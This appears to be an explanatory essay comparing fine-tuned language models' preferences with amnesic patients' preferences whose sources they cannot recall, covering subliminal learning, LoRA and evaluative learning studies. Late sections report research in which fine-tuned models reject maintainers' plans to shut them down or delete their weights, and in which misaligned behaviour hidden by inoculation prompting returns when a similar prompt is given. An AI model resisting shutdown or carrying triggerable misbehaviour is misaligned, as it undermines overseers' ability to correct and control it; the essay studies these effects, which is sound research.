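# Trained preferences without known sources: language models compared with amnesic patients

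## What does it mean to have a preference without knowing its source?

People often like or dislike something without being able to say why. The most extreme cases occur in dense amnesia, a severe loss of the ability to form new memories of facts and events, usually after brain damage. Some patients come to favour one person over another but recall nothing of the experiences that taught them to. Something that looks similar can happen in language models, the systems behind chatbots. After a developer trains a model further on a set of texts, the model may favour a certain animal, product or opinion, yet its answers may not correctly explain where that tendency came from.

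In *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* (1985), Johnson, Kim and Risse showed photographs of two men to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, an amnesia that most often follows chronic alcohol abuse. Invented biographies portrayed one man as good and the other as bad. About 20 days later, the patients recalled virtually none of the biographies, yet 78% of them preferred the good man. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model from Alibaba, on lists of three-digit numbers. A copy of the same model had written the lists while instructed to love cats. The lists held only digits and separators, yet after training, the share of the model's answers that named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 9.5% to 39.0%.

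Both results are shifts in a tendency. About a fifth of the patients did not prefer the good man, and the trained model still did not name a cat in most of its answers. The number-list effect seems to be real, since *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed it in the same model, with some differences in the size of the effect from animal to animal.

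### Preference, preference knowledge and source knowledge

A preference, in a sense that fits both a patient and a program, is a stable tendency to choose, favour or praise something. Experimenters measure it from responses. Johnson and colleagues asked patients which man they preferred and collected ratings of each. Nief and colleagues put 50 different questions to the model, sampled 100 answers to each, and counted the answers that contained the animal's name. The patients presumably felt something when they looked at the photographs, but no argument about the sources of preferences depends on whether a model feels anything.

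The word "stable" in the definition is hard to apply here. Developers usually place a standing instruction, the system prompt, ahead of a conversation, and Qwen's default one describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. The cat-trained model saw that prompt throughout its training. When Nief and colleagues removed it, only 2.6% of answers named the cat, and when they replaced it with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, 1.0% did. So the preference is stable across many questions but mostly disappears when the system prompt changes. "The model likes cats" is shorthand for a tendency that appears under particular conditions. Counting words is also an imperfect way to measure a preference, since models trained towards wolves often answer "wolverine", which the count misses.

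Preference knowledge is the ability to state correctly that one has a given preference. Source knowledge is knowing which experience, or which training data, produced it. A man who avoids a restaurant, says he dislikes it and remembers the meal that made him ill has both kinds of knowledge. If he forgets the meal, he loses source knowledge but still has the preference and knows that he has it. A manager who favours tall applicants and sincerely denies it has a preference without preference knowledge, and so cannot say where it came from either.

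People often keep a liking after forgetting what it was based on. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* (Olson, Heberlein and colleagues, 2013) cites a review which found that healthy people commonly form impressions of others as they go along, without consciously remembering the attributes that led to them. Amnesia makes this loss faster and nearly complete. According to *Alcohol-Related Thiamine Deficiency*, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome can fail to recall the interviewer's name, or even that the meeting took place, within minutes of a long interview. This makes it much easier to rule out that a patient is relying on an unreported memory of the original lesson.

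It is hard to test whether a language model knows its own preferences. If a model answers "the cat" when asked for its favourite animal, experimenters count that answer as the preference itself, so it isn't independent evidence that the model can describe itself. A proper test needs a preference that appears in one kind of output and a question that calls for another kind. For example, a model's shopping advice might favour one brand of laptop, and a user might then ask the model whether its advice favours any brand. If the model could reliably answer such questions correctly, and for more than this one brand, that would count as preference knowledge in the same functional sense in which the leaning counts as a preference.

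Knowledge of a preference's source can be more or less specific. "Something in my training" is a true but useless answer for almost any preference a model has. A better answer would identify the dataset, or at least the kind of data. For the cat-trained model, a full answer would mention both the number lists and the copy of the model that wrote them while instructed to love cats. The numbers alone would not explain the preference, because nothing in them is a reason to like cats. In the photograph study, by contrast, anyone who reads the biographies can see why a person would prefer the good man. A source can therefore cause a preference without supplying a reason for it, so a model can give plausible reasons for liking cats without identifying where the preference came from.

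### What amnesic patients lose and keep

Declarative memory is memory that a person can state, covering both general knowledge and events from their own life. Non-declarative memory is learning that shows in behaviour without the person having to recall anything. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) lists habits, skills, simple conditioning and priming (a change in how readily someone processes a thing after an earlier encounter with it). This second category is defined largely by what it excludes, and *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* describes it as a collection of phenomena with different bases in the brain rather than one coherent system.

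The distinction came from work with patients. Damage to the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe that contains the hippocampus, severely impairs new declarative memory but leaves much else intact. H.M., the most famous patient with such damage, could still hold a number in mind for a short time and kept his childhood memories. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, points out that people with profound amnesia can also learn the emotional value of experiences and use it to make decisions. Psychologists usually use the term evaluative learning for coming to like or dislike something through what accompanied it or what one learned about it, as in the photograph study.

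The two-way division is still the standard account, but it is not settled. Hannula, Minor and Slabbekoorn (2023) call it a mainstay of current work "despite mounting evidence" that the medial temporal lobe contributes to more than the theory assigns to it. Comparisons between language models and amnesic patients therefore rely on a theory of the patients that may need revision.

People with source amnesia can remember a fact but not how they learned it. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède read a story to a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome. A few minutes later she could sometimes give details from it, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the idea had just passed through her mind. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) studied this experimentally in *Retrieval without Recollection*. Two experimenters told eight patients with memory disorders made-up facts about people,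 such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, and tested them after one or four intervening questions. In nearly 40% of the trials where a patient gave the right fact, the patient did not recollect that either experimenter had supplied it.

Schacter and colleagues reserved the term "source amnesia" for cases in which someone remembers a fact but attributes it to a guess, a newspaper or some other source outside the experiment. They used "source forgetting" for the milder error of remembering that one of the experimenters supplied the fact but naming the wrong one. Healthy participants whose recall was as poor as the patients' often made the milder error but rarely the severe one. A model that correctly attributes a preference to fine-tuning but names the wrong dataset makes an error similar to source forgetting.

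A patient with source amnesia still has the fact, so he can say "fireman" and check whether it is right. The patients in the photograph study had lost almost all of the facts but kept a liking. The biography was both the content of the lesson and the source of the preference, so losing it left them with an attitude but not the grounds for it. Calling this source amnesia would blur a real difference between the two conditions.

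*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) applied the term "source amnesia" to language models that give information without an accurate account of its origin. In its example, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B described detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and, when asked for a citation, invented a paper and summarized it. The model gave a wrong answer about its source, but unlike in Schacter's experiment, nobody had established what the source was. The description may have drawn on thousands of texts. The example also concerns facts rather than preferences, and a trained preference might resemble source amnesia, the photograph case, or neither.

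### Where a language model holds what it has learned

A language model is a large calculation that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its weights are the numbers that determine how the calculation goes; Qwen2.5-7B has about seven billion. Training runs text through the model and slightly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the number-list experiment, this dataset had 10,000 examples, and training went through them three times.

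Developers often fine-tune without touching the original weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small add-on called an adapter. Much of a model consists of tables of weights, and for each such table W₀ that the method covers, it uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where W₀ stays frozen, B and A are two thin tables that training adjusts, r is the rank (the width of the thin tables) and α is a number the developer picks to set the strength of the change. The saving is large. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 holds 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 for it holds 64,000. An adapter is also separable: one can take it off and have the original model back, or, as Nief and colleagues did, switch it on for some tokens in a text and off for others. Nothing comparable is possible with a patient, whose brain before the lesson is no longer available for comparison.

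Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes while it processes a particular text. They differ with every input and belong only to that run. The weights do not change during use, so a model can refer back to the start of an hour-long conversation only because the earlier text is still part of its input. When a product appears to remember a user from one week to the next, its software has usually saved notes outside the model and put them back into the input.

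The comparison with the photograph study concerns what the model retained from training. A trained preference remains in the weights from an earlier period when they could change, much as the patient's liking outlasted the session that produced it. Because the weights are now fixed, every chatbot can also be loosely compared to an amnesic who is always meeting the user for the first time, but that is a different comparison.

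### Three ways to recover a source

One way to recover the source of a preference is to ask the model. The source is recoverable this way if the model's answers identify the data that produced the preference more accurately than a guess by someone who knew only the preference. The comparison matters because a model that favours cats could guess that it trained on texts about cats and often be right, though the guess would be wrong for the model that trained on number lists.

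Another way is to inspect the model's weights and activations, where researchers can already find preferences. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared a model's average activations before and after it trained on number lists. The difference pointed in much the same direction as the shift caused by instructing the model to love the animal. Adding that direction to the untrained model's activations made it favour the animal more often. A direction used this way to change a model's behaviour is called a steering vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead uses a method called SALVE to recover written prompts from trained models, and checks whether those prompts name the animal. Both methods look for the preference itself, so an inspector who learned from them that a model favours cats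 would still not know whether the cause was number lists, cat stories or a customer's chat logs.

The remaining way is to consult the developer's records, which include the training files, the logs and notes on where each file came from. These can be complete even when the model itself provides no information. *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory in language models (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), rates stores outside the weights as giving the strongest support for tracing where information came from, and memory inside the model as giving the weakest support for auditing and deletion. Those ratings concern the design of memory systems, but they also fit fine-tuning, where the dataset is a file that someone can open and the weights carry no labels. Records can also be incomplete. A developer who kept the number lists but discarded the instruction behind them would have every training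 example and still see no obvious sign of a connection to cats.

The photograph study has a counterpart to each of these ways of finding a preference's source. When asked, the patients could recall almost nothing of the biographies. A brain scan might show a reaction to a face without showing the biography behind it. The experimenters had invented the biographies, so their notes recorded everything. The source was lost only to the patients, but "the source is lost" is easily misread as the much stronger claim that nobody could find it.

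For models, then, we would need to establish for each route whether the source of a trained preference is unavailable from the model's own answers, from inspection of its internals, from the people who hold the records, or from some combination of these. The patients had an experience whose content they could no longer retrieve, and the standard explanation is that damage to one memory system left others working. A model might give equally uninformative answers because training never stored a record of the source, because it stored one that questions fail to draw out, or because the model's knowledge and preferences actually sit in separable parts. Similar answers from patients and models would not show which of these explanations is correct. Han and colleagues borrow terms from the study of human memory but caution that doing so is not evidence that the two kinds of memory are equivalent.

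## What have experiments with amnesic patients shown?

The photograph study in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* was the second of two experiments that Johnson, Kim and Risse ran with the same people. Besides the patients, they tested alcoholics without the syndrome and non-alcoholics, all of similar age and education. In the first experiment, they played unfamiliar melodies and five minutes later tested everyone's preferences among those and new ones. Hearing a melody beforehand increased liking for it as much in the patients as in the controls, although the patients were significantly worse at recognising which melodies they had heard.

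### Two photographed men

In the second experiment, the experimenters gave people reasons to prefer one of two men. According to Olson and colleagues, the good man's deeds included saving someone's life, and the bad man's included abusing his wife. The experimenters tested the patients three times, from about two hours to about 20 days later. Each time, they showed photographs of the two men and asked which one the patient liked better and which was nicer. In each session, between 78% and 89% of the patients liked the good man better. The figure was lowest at 20 days, but the preference had weakened little.

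The group was probably very small. Seven patients out of nine would give 78% and eight out of nine would give 89%, so the difference between sessions would be one patient. If nine patients guessed at random, at least seven would pick the good man about 9% of the time, and at least eight about 2% of the time. The choices at 20 days would then be weak evidence by themselves, but the patients also rated the bad man less favourably, which adds some support. Repeated testing may have helped the preference last, because a patient who picked the good man after two hours had in effect practised picking him.

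The patients' ratings were less extreme than the controls'. This may be because amnesia weakens evaluative learning, or because a control who still remembered that a man had abused his wife could mark him down for that, on top of any dislike that had formed separately. In *Detestable or marvelous?* (2010), people with damage to both hippocampi judged the morals of strangers before and after seeing scenarios in which the strangers behaved well, badly or neutrally. Despite their severe memory impairment, they changed their judgements more than people with other brain damage did. The researchers suggest that the hippocampus provides context that people need for an appropriate judgement. If so, a patient without that context might react more strongly than a healthy person would.

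### Leftover memory of the facts

The main objection to the photograph study is that the patients may have remembered more than they could report. A patient who vaguely remembered that one man had done something terrible would choose the other man, without any separate emotional learning. Recalling a biography unaided is also much harder than choosing between two faces, so a memory too weak for recall might still be enough to guide the choice.

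People with profound amnesia can retain some factual knowledge. *Like a rolling stone* describes GA, who became amnesic after brain surgery at 19. His care service reported that he was unaware of his mother's death, but in the psychotherapy that followed, he said that she was gone, though he was unsure of the year. Turnbull's 2018 slides, *Remembering and feeling*, describe another patient, JL, who argued with his therapist over whether cars could cross a certain bridge in Dublin. Six weeks later, he said that he had gone to look at it and had been wrong. Other people may have reminded both men, but they had still retained some of the facts.

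An easier memory test can detect some of these fragments of memory. Blessing, Keil and colleagues (2012), in *Affective Learning and Psychophysiological Reactivity in Dementia Patients*, repeated much of the photograph design with 16 dementia patients, most of whom had Alzheimer's disease, and 12 healthy people of similar age. Each participant rated three men's faces, heard a pleasant biography for one, an unpleasant one for another and a neutral one for the third, and returned after 190 minutes. The experimenters first showed each face beside a new one and asked which was more familiar. The patients averaged 1.63 correct answers out of 3, where guessing would give 1.5. They recalled nothing from the biographies, while the healthy group recalled 8.5 details on average. The patients' ratings still shifted in the direction of the biographies. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment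 of theirs in which such changes were still present after 22 hours.

These results make leftover memory a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out. The scoring gave a point for recalling "He stole a car" but nothing for an answer as vague as "he did something bad", and a memory that vague could still guide the choice. Asking patients to match the faces to good or bad deeds would not solve the problem, because someone who has come to dislike a face will probably guess that its owner did the bad things.

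Tranel and Damasio (1993), in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*, instead chose a patient with very little fact memory to rely on. Boswell had severe difficulty learning facts of every kind, including new faces. His brain damage covered the entire medial temporal lobe on both sides, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, a structure involved in emotional reactions, and extended to connected areas of cortex further forward.

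Boswell learned from how people treated him. *Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) describes how accomplices of the experimenters met him and played a good, a neutral or a bad character. After a week, he looked at sets of photographs that included one of these people and a stranger, and had to pick the person he would like best. He chose the good character almost 80% of the time and the bad character virtually never. If each set held two faces, guessing would give 50%, so his avoidance of the bad character is more striking. He showed no memory of the people when asked open questions or given hints. Olson and colleagues add that he preferred the pleasant person to the neutral one and the neutral one to the curt one, so he had acquired both a liking and a dislike.

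Tranel and Damasio argue that only a patient like Boswell allows this demonstration, because in anyone with normal or partly impaired fact learning, "fact memory will contaminate the performance". A healthy person who avoids someone rude may be acting on a remembered insult, an acquired dislike or both, and the choice doesn't show which. By this standard, results from the Korsakoff's and dementia patients cannot prove that likes form without fact memory.

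The other results are still worth considering. Boswell's choices show that a person with almost no memory for facts can acquire likes, which makes the same explanation plausible for patients who remember slightly more. But Boswell was one man with unusual brain damage, and his results do not fit easily with Todorov and Olson's *Robust learning of affective trait associations with faces*, in which patients learned such likes after damage to the hippocampus but not after damage that also included the amygdala and temporal pole.

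### Learning from wins and losses

The two photographed men were easy to tell apart because everything about each man supported the same judgement of him. The Iowa Gambling Task is harder because players repeatedly take cards from four decks that all bring both wins and losses. Some decks pay generously but lose money in the long run, while others pay less but make money overall. Nobody tells the players which decks are which, but healthy players gradually shift towards the better ones.

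SL, an 85-year-old man with profound amnesia after a stroke, played the game in three successive weeks. Turnbull and colleagues report that he did as well as healthy players each week, and much better in one of them. He could not recall anything about the previous sessions or recognise the examiner. The experimenters changed the pattern of rewards between sessions, so a leftover memory of which deck had been good would not have helped him and might have misled him. His scores are therefore evidence of fresh learning within each session, but they do not show that a preference for a deck lasted from one week to the next.

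SL's manner towards the examiner is better evidence that something lasted. According to Turnbull, SL was at first polite but unsure who the examiner was or why they were meeting, and he kept asking. In later sessions he greeted the examiner warmly and asked far fewer questions, although he still had no awareness of the earlier tasks. This is an observation of one man's behaviour, without controlled choices like those Boswell made.

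SL may also have had some usable memory. In a separate test, he was given the same word pairs 40 times and never recalled one, but he was remarkably good at recognising them. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that he had stored an emotional marker with each pair, or that repeated exposure had made the pairs feel pleasant. A simpler possibility is that part of his ordinary recognition memory had survived, which would make him the kind of patient Tranel and Damasio warned about.

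Most other amnesic patients who tried the task failed. *Decision-making in amnesia* (2006) tested whether a player needs explicit memory to acquire a preference for the better decks. The study recorded choices and skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotional arousal. Turnbull and colleagues report that two of the 11 patients developed a preference and nine stayed at chance. Measuring skin conductance required a ten-second wait between cards, whereas SL had played without one. The wait might have caused the failures, since a patient playing quickly could perhaps keep the last few results in mind.

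Gupta, Duff and colleagues (2009) tested that explanation in *Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making*. Five patients with profound amnesia and damage to both hippocampi played once with six-second waits and once without. Healthy players learned to prefer the better decks both times, but the patients did not learn either time. The team concluded that declarative memory plays a significant part in this kind of decision. Counting SL, three of the 17 amnesic patients in these studies learned to prefer the better decks. Mr A, a man with Alzheimer's disease, also performed consistently above chance over three weeks.

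Reports from healthy players help explain why so many patients failed. Turnbull and colleagues cite an experiment in which players could describe the decks as good or bad after about 20 cards, and most could correctly identify the good ones after 50. People normally play with the help of knowledge they can state, so a patient who cannot accumulate it is at a disadvantage. In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues also consider whether good play depends on imagining the future personal consequences of a choice. On either account, SL looks like an exception. There is much better evidence that amnesic patients can learn to prefer something consistently good to something consistently bad.

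### Likes that come without a reason

In evaluative conditioning, experimenters repeatedly show something neutral together with something a person already likes or dislikes, and the person's feelings about the neutral thing tend to shift in the same direction. Unlike the biographies, this procedure gives people no reason for the preference.

Blessing, Zöllig and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluative Conditioning with Facial Stimuli in Dementia Patients*, tested evaluative conditioning with 15 dementia patients and 14 healthy people. Each participant rated 12 faces on a scale from 1 to 9. The experimenters then selected that person's most liked face, least liked face and four neutral faces from the middle of the ranking. One neutral face always came before the liked face, another before the disliked face and a third before the fourth neutral face. Participants saw each pair ten times and then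 rated the faces again. To hide the purpose, the experimenters had told them that the study was about mood.

The patients' average rating of the neutral face that came before the liked one rose from 4.93 to 6.63, while their average rating of the one that came before the disliked face fell from 5.07 to 4.00. When the experimenters asked which face had followed each neutral face, the patients answered correctly 24.4% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three options.

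These changes are sizeable but hard to interpret, because the healthy group showed no significant effect. Blessing and colleagues found that two healthy participants had changed their ratings strongly in the opposite direction. Without those two, the healthy group did show an effect, but excluding people after seeing the results makes that result less reliable. The researchers also acknowledge that the patients may have responded to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

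The memory test came after the pictures, so the patients may have noticed the pairings while they watched and then forgotten them. The healthy participants could not match the faces either, with 31% correct, so forgetting the pairings did not require brain damage. The second ratings came directly after the pictures, so the experiment does not show how long the new preferences would last.

Alzheimer's disease impairs some kinds of emotional learning. In an experiment that Blessing, Keil and colleagues cite, participants sometimes heard a loud noise when they saw a green rectangle, but never when they saw a red one. Healthy people developed different skin conductance responses to the two colours, but the patients did not. The patients still reacted to the noise itself, so they had not simply stopped responding.

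Another way to rule out memory of the facts is to stop people from learning them. Pine, Mendelsohn and Dudai (2014) did this with healthy adults in *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates*. They flashed Japanese characters for 50 milliseconds between two jumbled images that masked them. After each flash, the participants decided whether to press a key. Pressing it always won one shekel after some characters and always lost one after others. The participants made the better choice 51.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

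The next day, the experimenters made a win and a loss equally likely for every character. On the third day, they showed the characters in plain view and asked which ones people preferred. The 21 people in the main comparison group chose the characters that had originally won money about twice as often as those that had lost it, even though their key presses no longer favoured the winning characters by then. Most of the preference came from avoiding the losing characters. A second group, who had a short reminder of the characters before the second day's trials, showed no such preference. Pine and colleagues think the associations became temporarily open to change when people recalled them.

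The checks for awareness were thorough. The experimenters excluded two people who could tell two flashed characters apart better than chance, and the remaining participants could not. On the third day, the comparison group claimed to recognise 57% of the characters they had encountered and 56% of new ones. The evidence for the preference is weaker. It rests on about 55 choices against 29, and the main test treated repeated choices by the same person as independent. A separate analysis that allowed for this repetition also found a difference, but only narrowly.

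Healthy people can also end up with preferences that differ from their original judgements. Olson and colleagues gave 23 students descriptions of lucky men, such as one who found five dollars, and unlucky men, such as one who spent three hours stuck in a lift. When the students rated the men immediately, they liked the unlucky ones slightly more, by 4.00 to 3.79 on a six-point scale. Other participants, who rated the men after a delay, preferred the lucky ones. Olson and colleagues propose that favouring the unlucky takes deliberate sympathy, which requires remembering the misfortune. A good or bad feeling about a person can form more automatically and remain after the details are forgotten. A preference that remains after its source is forgotten may therefore be a poor guide to what the person would have concluded if they had remembered the facts.

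### What a model would have to match

The photograph study shows the clearest pattern to compare with language models. The Korsakoff's patients could say which man they liked better and which was nicer, but could recall almost nothing that either man had done. Boswell's case is the most extreme, because he could not even recall having met the people he preferred or avoided. A model with the same pattern would favour one person over another, state that preference correctly, and be unable to give the information from which it had learned the preference.

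Most of the patients still had the preference after 20 days, although their ratings were milder than the controls'. Waiting would not change a language model whose weights are fixed, so the nearest equivalent would be to train it further on unrelated material and see whether the preference remained.

The comparison also depends on what was taught. The biographies were ordinary descriptions of good and bad behaviour, which the patients could understand when they heard them but soon forgot. The closest match would be a model trained on readable descriptions of two people. The number lists that made a model favour cats are a poorer match because they contain no favourable descriptions of cats. Even the masked characters in Pine and colleagues' experiment were really linked to winning or losing money.

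A comparison with language models would also need an equivalent of the healthy control group. In the dementia study with biographies, healthy people heard the same kind of material and remembered 8.5 details on average, so the patients' lack of recall was not just because the stories were forgettable. If a model favours the good person but cannot reproduce the description, researchers would need to show that a suitable comparison model can reproduce it after the same training. Otherwise, the training may have been too brief for any model to learn the details.

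## How does fine-tuning instil a preference, and is anything forgotten?

The Korsakoff's patients heard and understood the two biographies, then forgot nearly everything in them. Language models might forget their training texts in a similar way, or they might never hold those texts in a form that they could forget. Following one text through training helps show which is more likely.

### One training step

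Suppose a developer wants a model to favour tea over coffee, and one training example pairs a question about what to drink with the answer "Tea". The training software runs the question through the model, which assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software uses the probability of "Tea" to calculate a number called the loss, which is higher when that probability is lower. It then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It moves each weight a short way in the direction that reduces the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far. It then discards the activations from that run and moves on to other examples.

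A model with a single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Let w be the strength of a preference for A over B, and let the probability of choosing A be

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

When w is 0, the model chooses A half the time. For an example whose answer is A, the standard loss is −ln p and its gradient is −(1 − p), so the step is

new w = w + (learning rate) × (1 − p)

With a learning rate of 0.5, the first example moves w from 0 to 0.25 and the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.56. A second identical example adds only 0.22 to w, because the error is smaller. Training on an answer therefore changes the model less when the model already assigns that answer a high probability.

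This calculation uses nothing from the example except the answer, A. A glowing review of tea and a doctor's warning about coffee would both take w to 0.25 if each ended with someone choosing tea. Inspecting w afterwards would reveal the preference and its strength, but not the text that produced it. If the next example favoured coffee, w would drop to about −0.03, leaving almost no sign of any training.

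A real model has billions of weights rather than one, so each gradient is a list of billions of numbers. The review and the warning contain different words, so their gradients differ and the two texts will usually leave different traces. *AI Engram*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a method for isolating the traces of individual memories that are entangled in the same weights. The one-weight model therefore proves that a preference can exist without any record of its source, but not that large models lack such records.

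### From late buses to "I don't know"

A real model uses the same weights for many kinds of answer, so training on one kind can change the others. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, measured how far such changes spread. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a single core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", affects how a person reacts, what they notice, how they explain events and how willing they are to make an effort.

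The training data consisted of brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. An OpenAI model wrote a reaction to each event as someone holding each of six beliefs would: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter on each set of about 340 reactions. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. Only the reactions counted towards the loss, so training pushed the model to produce reactions of that kind but not to restate the events behind them.

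To test the result, the researchers used a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. The model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest average log probability per token. This measures a belief only as a tendency to choose certain replies, so a belief in this sense is also a trained preference. The main analysis used only the kinds of question that training had not covered, such as what the person would do or why the event happened. Before training, the models chose each belief in about one case in six on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief in 31% to 41% of cases. The rise was between 14 and 24 percentage points in all ten models, which ranged from 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights.

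Wu and colleagues tested the main simpler explanations that could account for such a rise. Fine-tuning might shift the answers whatever the data contained, so they also trained adapters on neutral reactions to the same events. These adapters raised the choice of "worthy" replies by 14 to 24 points but did not reproduce the pattern. Adapters trained on the worthy belief raised it by 5 to 17 points more than the neutral ones. Copied wording did not explain the rise either, because no reply in the questionnaire appeared in the training data, and the replies least similar to that data still gained 15 points.

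A general shift towards gloomier or more cheerful replies does not fully explain the results. When the models chose a reply with the same tone as the trained belief, they chose the trained belief itself about half the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The exception was training on being unlovable, which raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable". The clinicians who checked the questionnaire also confused these two beliefs more often than any others.

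The size of the shift depended on how the researchers presented the sentences. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were presented as the thoughts of someone named Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in a thought record and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same in two other models. Presenting the sentences as somebody else's or as teaching material therefore reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. The presentations also differed in format, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of whose thoughts they were.

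Qwen3-8B learned to predict the worksheet version of the text better than any other, yet that version shifted its choices least. The strength of a preference is therefore a poor guide to how well a model has learned the text that produced it.

In training, the models were told that they were an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When this instruction was removed or replaced with a standard assistant prompt, between 44% and 88% of the shift remained. The shift also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the incapable belief chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the capable one. A developer who searched the training data for the cause of the extra "I don't know" answers would find no factual questions there, only complaints about things like buses.

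The models may not have acquired a belief in Beck's full sense. In people, a belief about being incapable should matter most when competence is at stake, but the models' choices depended little on the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score that each reply received after a neutral opening, only 6.1 points of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B remained, and this remainder was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of what the model learned may have been a preference for certain kinds of reply regardless of the situation, which is cruder than the belief Beck's theory describes.

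### Preferences missing from the training data

The reactions at least expressed the attitude the models acquired. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tried to remove every preference from the data. They trained several versions of each of five open models, teaching each version a different meaning for the word "I" when the model uses it: its weights, the running process, the whole family of related models, its goal or its preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short dialogues that defined this self and stated when it would end. A separate model checked that no dialogue expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

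The researchers then described a maintainer's plan to end one of these things permanently, and asked the model to approve or reject it. Each version rejected the ending of its own "self" more often than the original model did. The increase averaged 45 percentage points for the weights, 52 for the process, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the goal. The models mostly became more willing to let the other things end, so they had not become more protective in general. When the plan was to delete the model's weights and shut it down, the versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but 18% of the time if the replacement was unrelated.

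Hao and Ho conclude that the effects cannot originate from the training data. This is true in the sense that no dialogue showed a model refusing anything, but the dialogues did teach the models that they would end under certain conditions, and human writing contains many characters who resist their own end. It seems likely that fine-tuning supplied the idea of a self and that the original training supplied the aversion to losing it. If so, the preference has two sources, and searching the 1,200 dialogues would reveal only one of them.

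Hao and Ho's study is limited because they trained every version with a single random seed and measured choices between fixed options in imagined scenarios. Still, 72 of the 75 comparisons between a trained version and its original model went in the predicted direction, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Other work also shows that fine-tuning data alone do not determine the result. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model specification, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then fine-tuned them. Two models that received identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specifications. Even the one-weight model depends on its history, since the example that adds 0.25 when w is 0 adds only 0.02 when w is 3. A complete answer to where a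 preference came from may therefore have to include what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

### Instructions that change the lesson

Developers can also change what a model learns from an example by putting an instruction before it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model to use both. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish.", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, though it still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

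Telling a model to speak Spanish during fine-tuning can stop it from learning to do so. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. The one-weight model shows how this could work. Suppose that an instruction to prefer A adds 3 to w while it is present. The probability of A is then 0.95, so the example leaves an error of 0.05 and raises w by about 0.02, compared with 0.25 without the instruction. Once the instruction is gone, the model chooses A 51% of the time, almost the same as before.

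On this account, an instruction should protect a model better if it brings out the trait more strongly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work that found this correlation. Tan and colleagues also tested the idea by using training to give an instruction its meaning. They first taught a model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt called it Bob, and in capitals when it called it Alice. Then they trained it on capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob." protected the model from learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice." protected it less from learning to write in capitals. These results give the explanation some support, though it does not predict all of them.

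An instruction given during training can also block one part of a lesson and leave another in place. Tan and colleagues trained a model to profess odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of answers makes a model behave badly much more widely. Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the harmful answers, but the odd tastes remained.

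The one-weight model leaves out the fact that a real model can learn to show a trait only when something like the instruction is present. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on bad advice with the same "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. With no system prompt, only 1.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, but this rose to 48.1% when the researchers put the instruction back.

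An order to be evil might produce some bad answers in any model, so that result alone is not conclusive. Tan and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because the prompt "You write secure code" brought out misaligned answers in a model that had trained on insecure code. Kwon and colleagues found that prompts revived the behaviour when they put the model into an internal state similar to the one produced by the training instruction, even if the wording was different. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the same thing can happen after two other remedies: mixing harmless examples into the data, and fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards.

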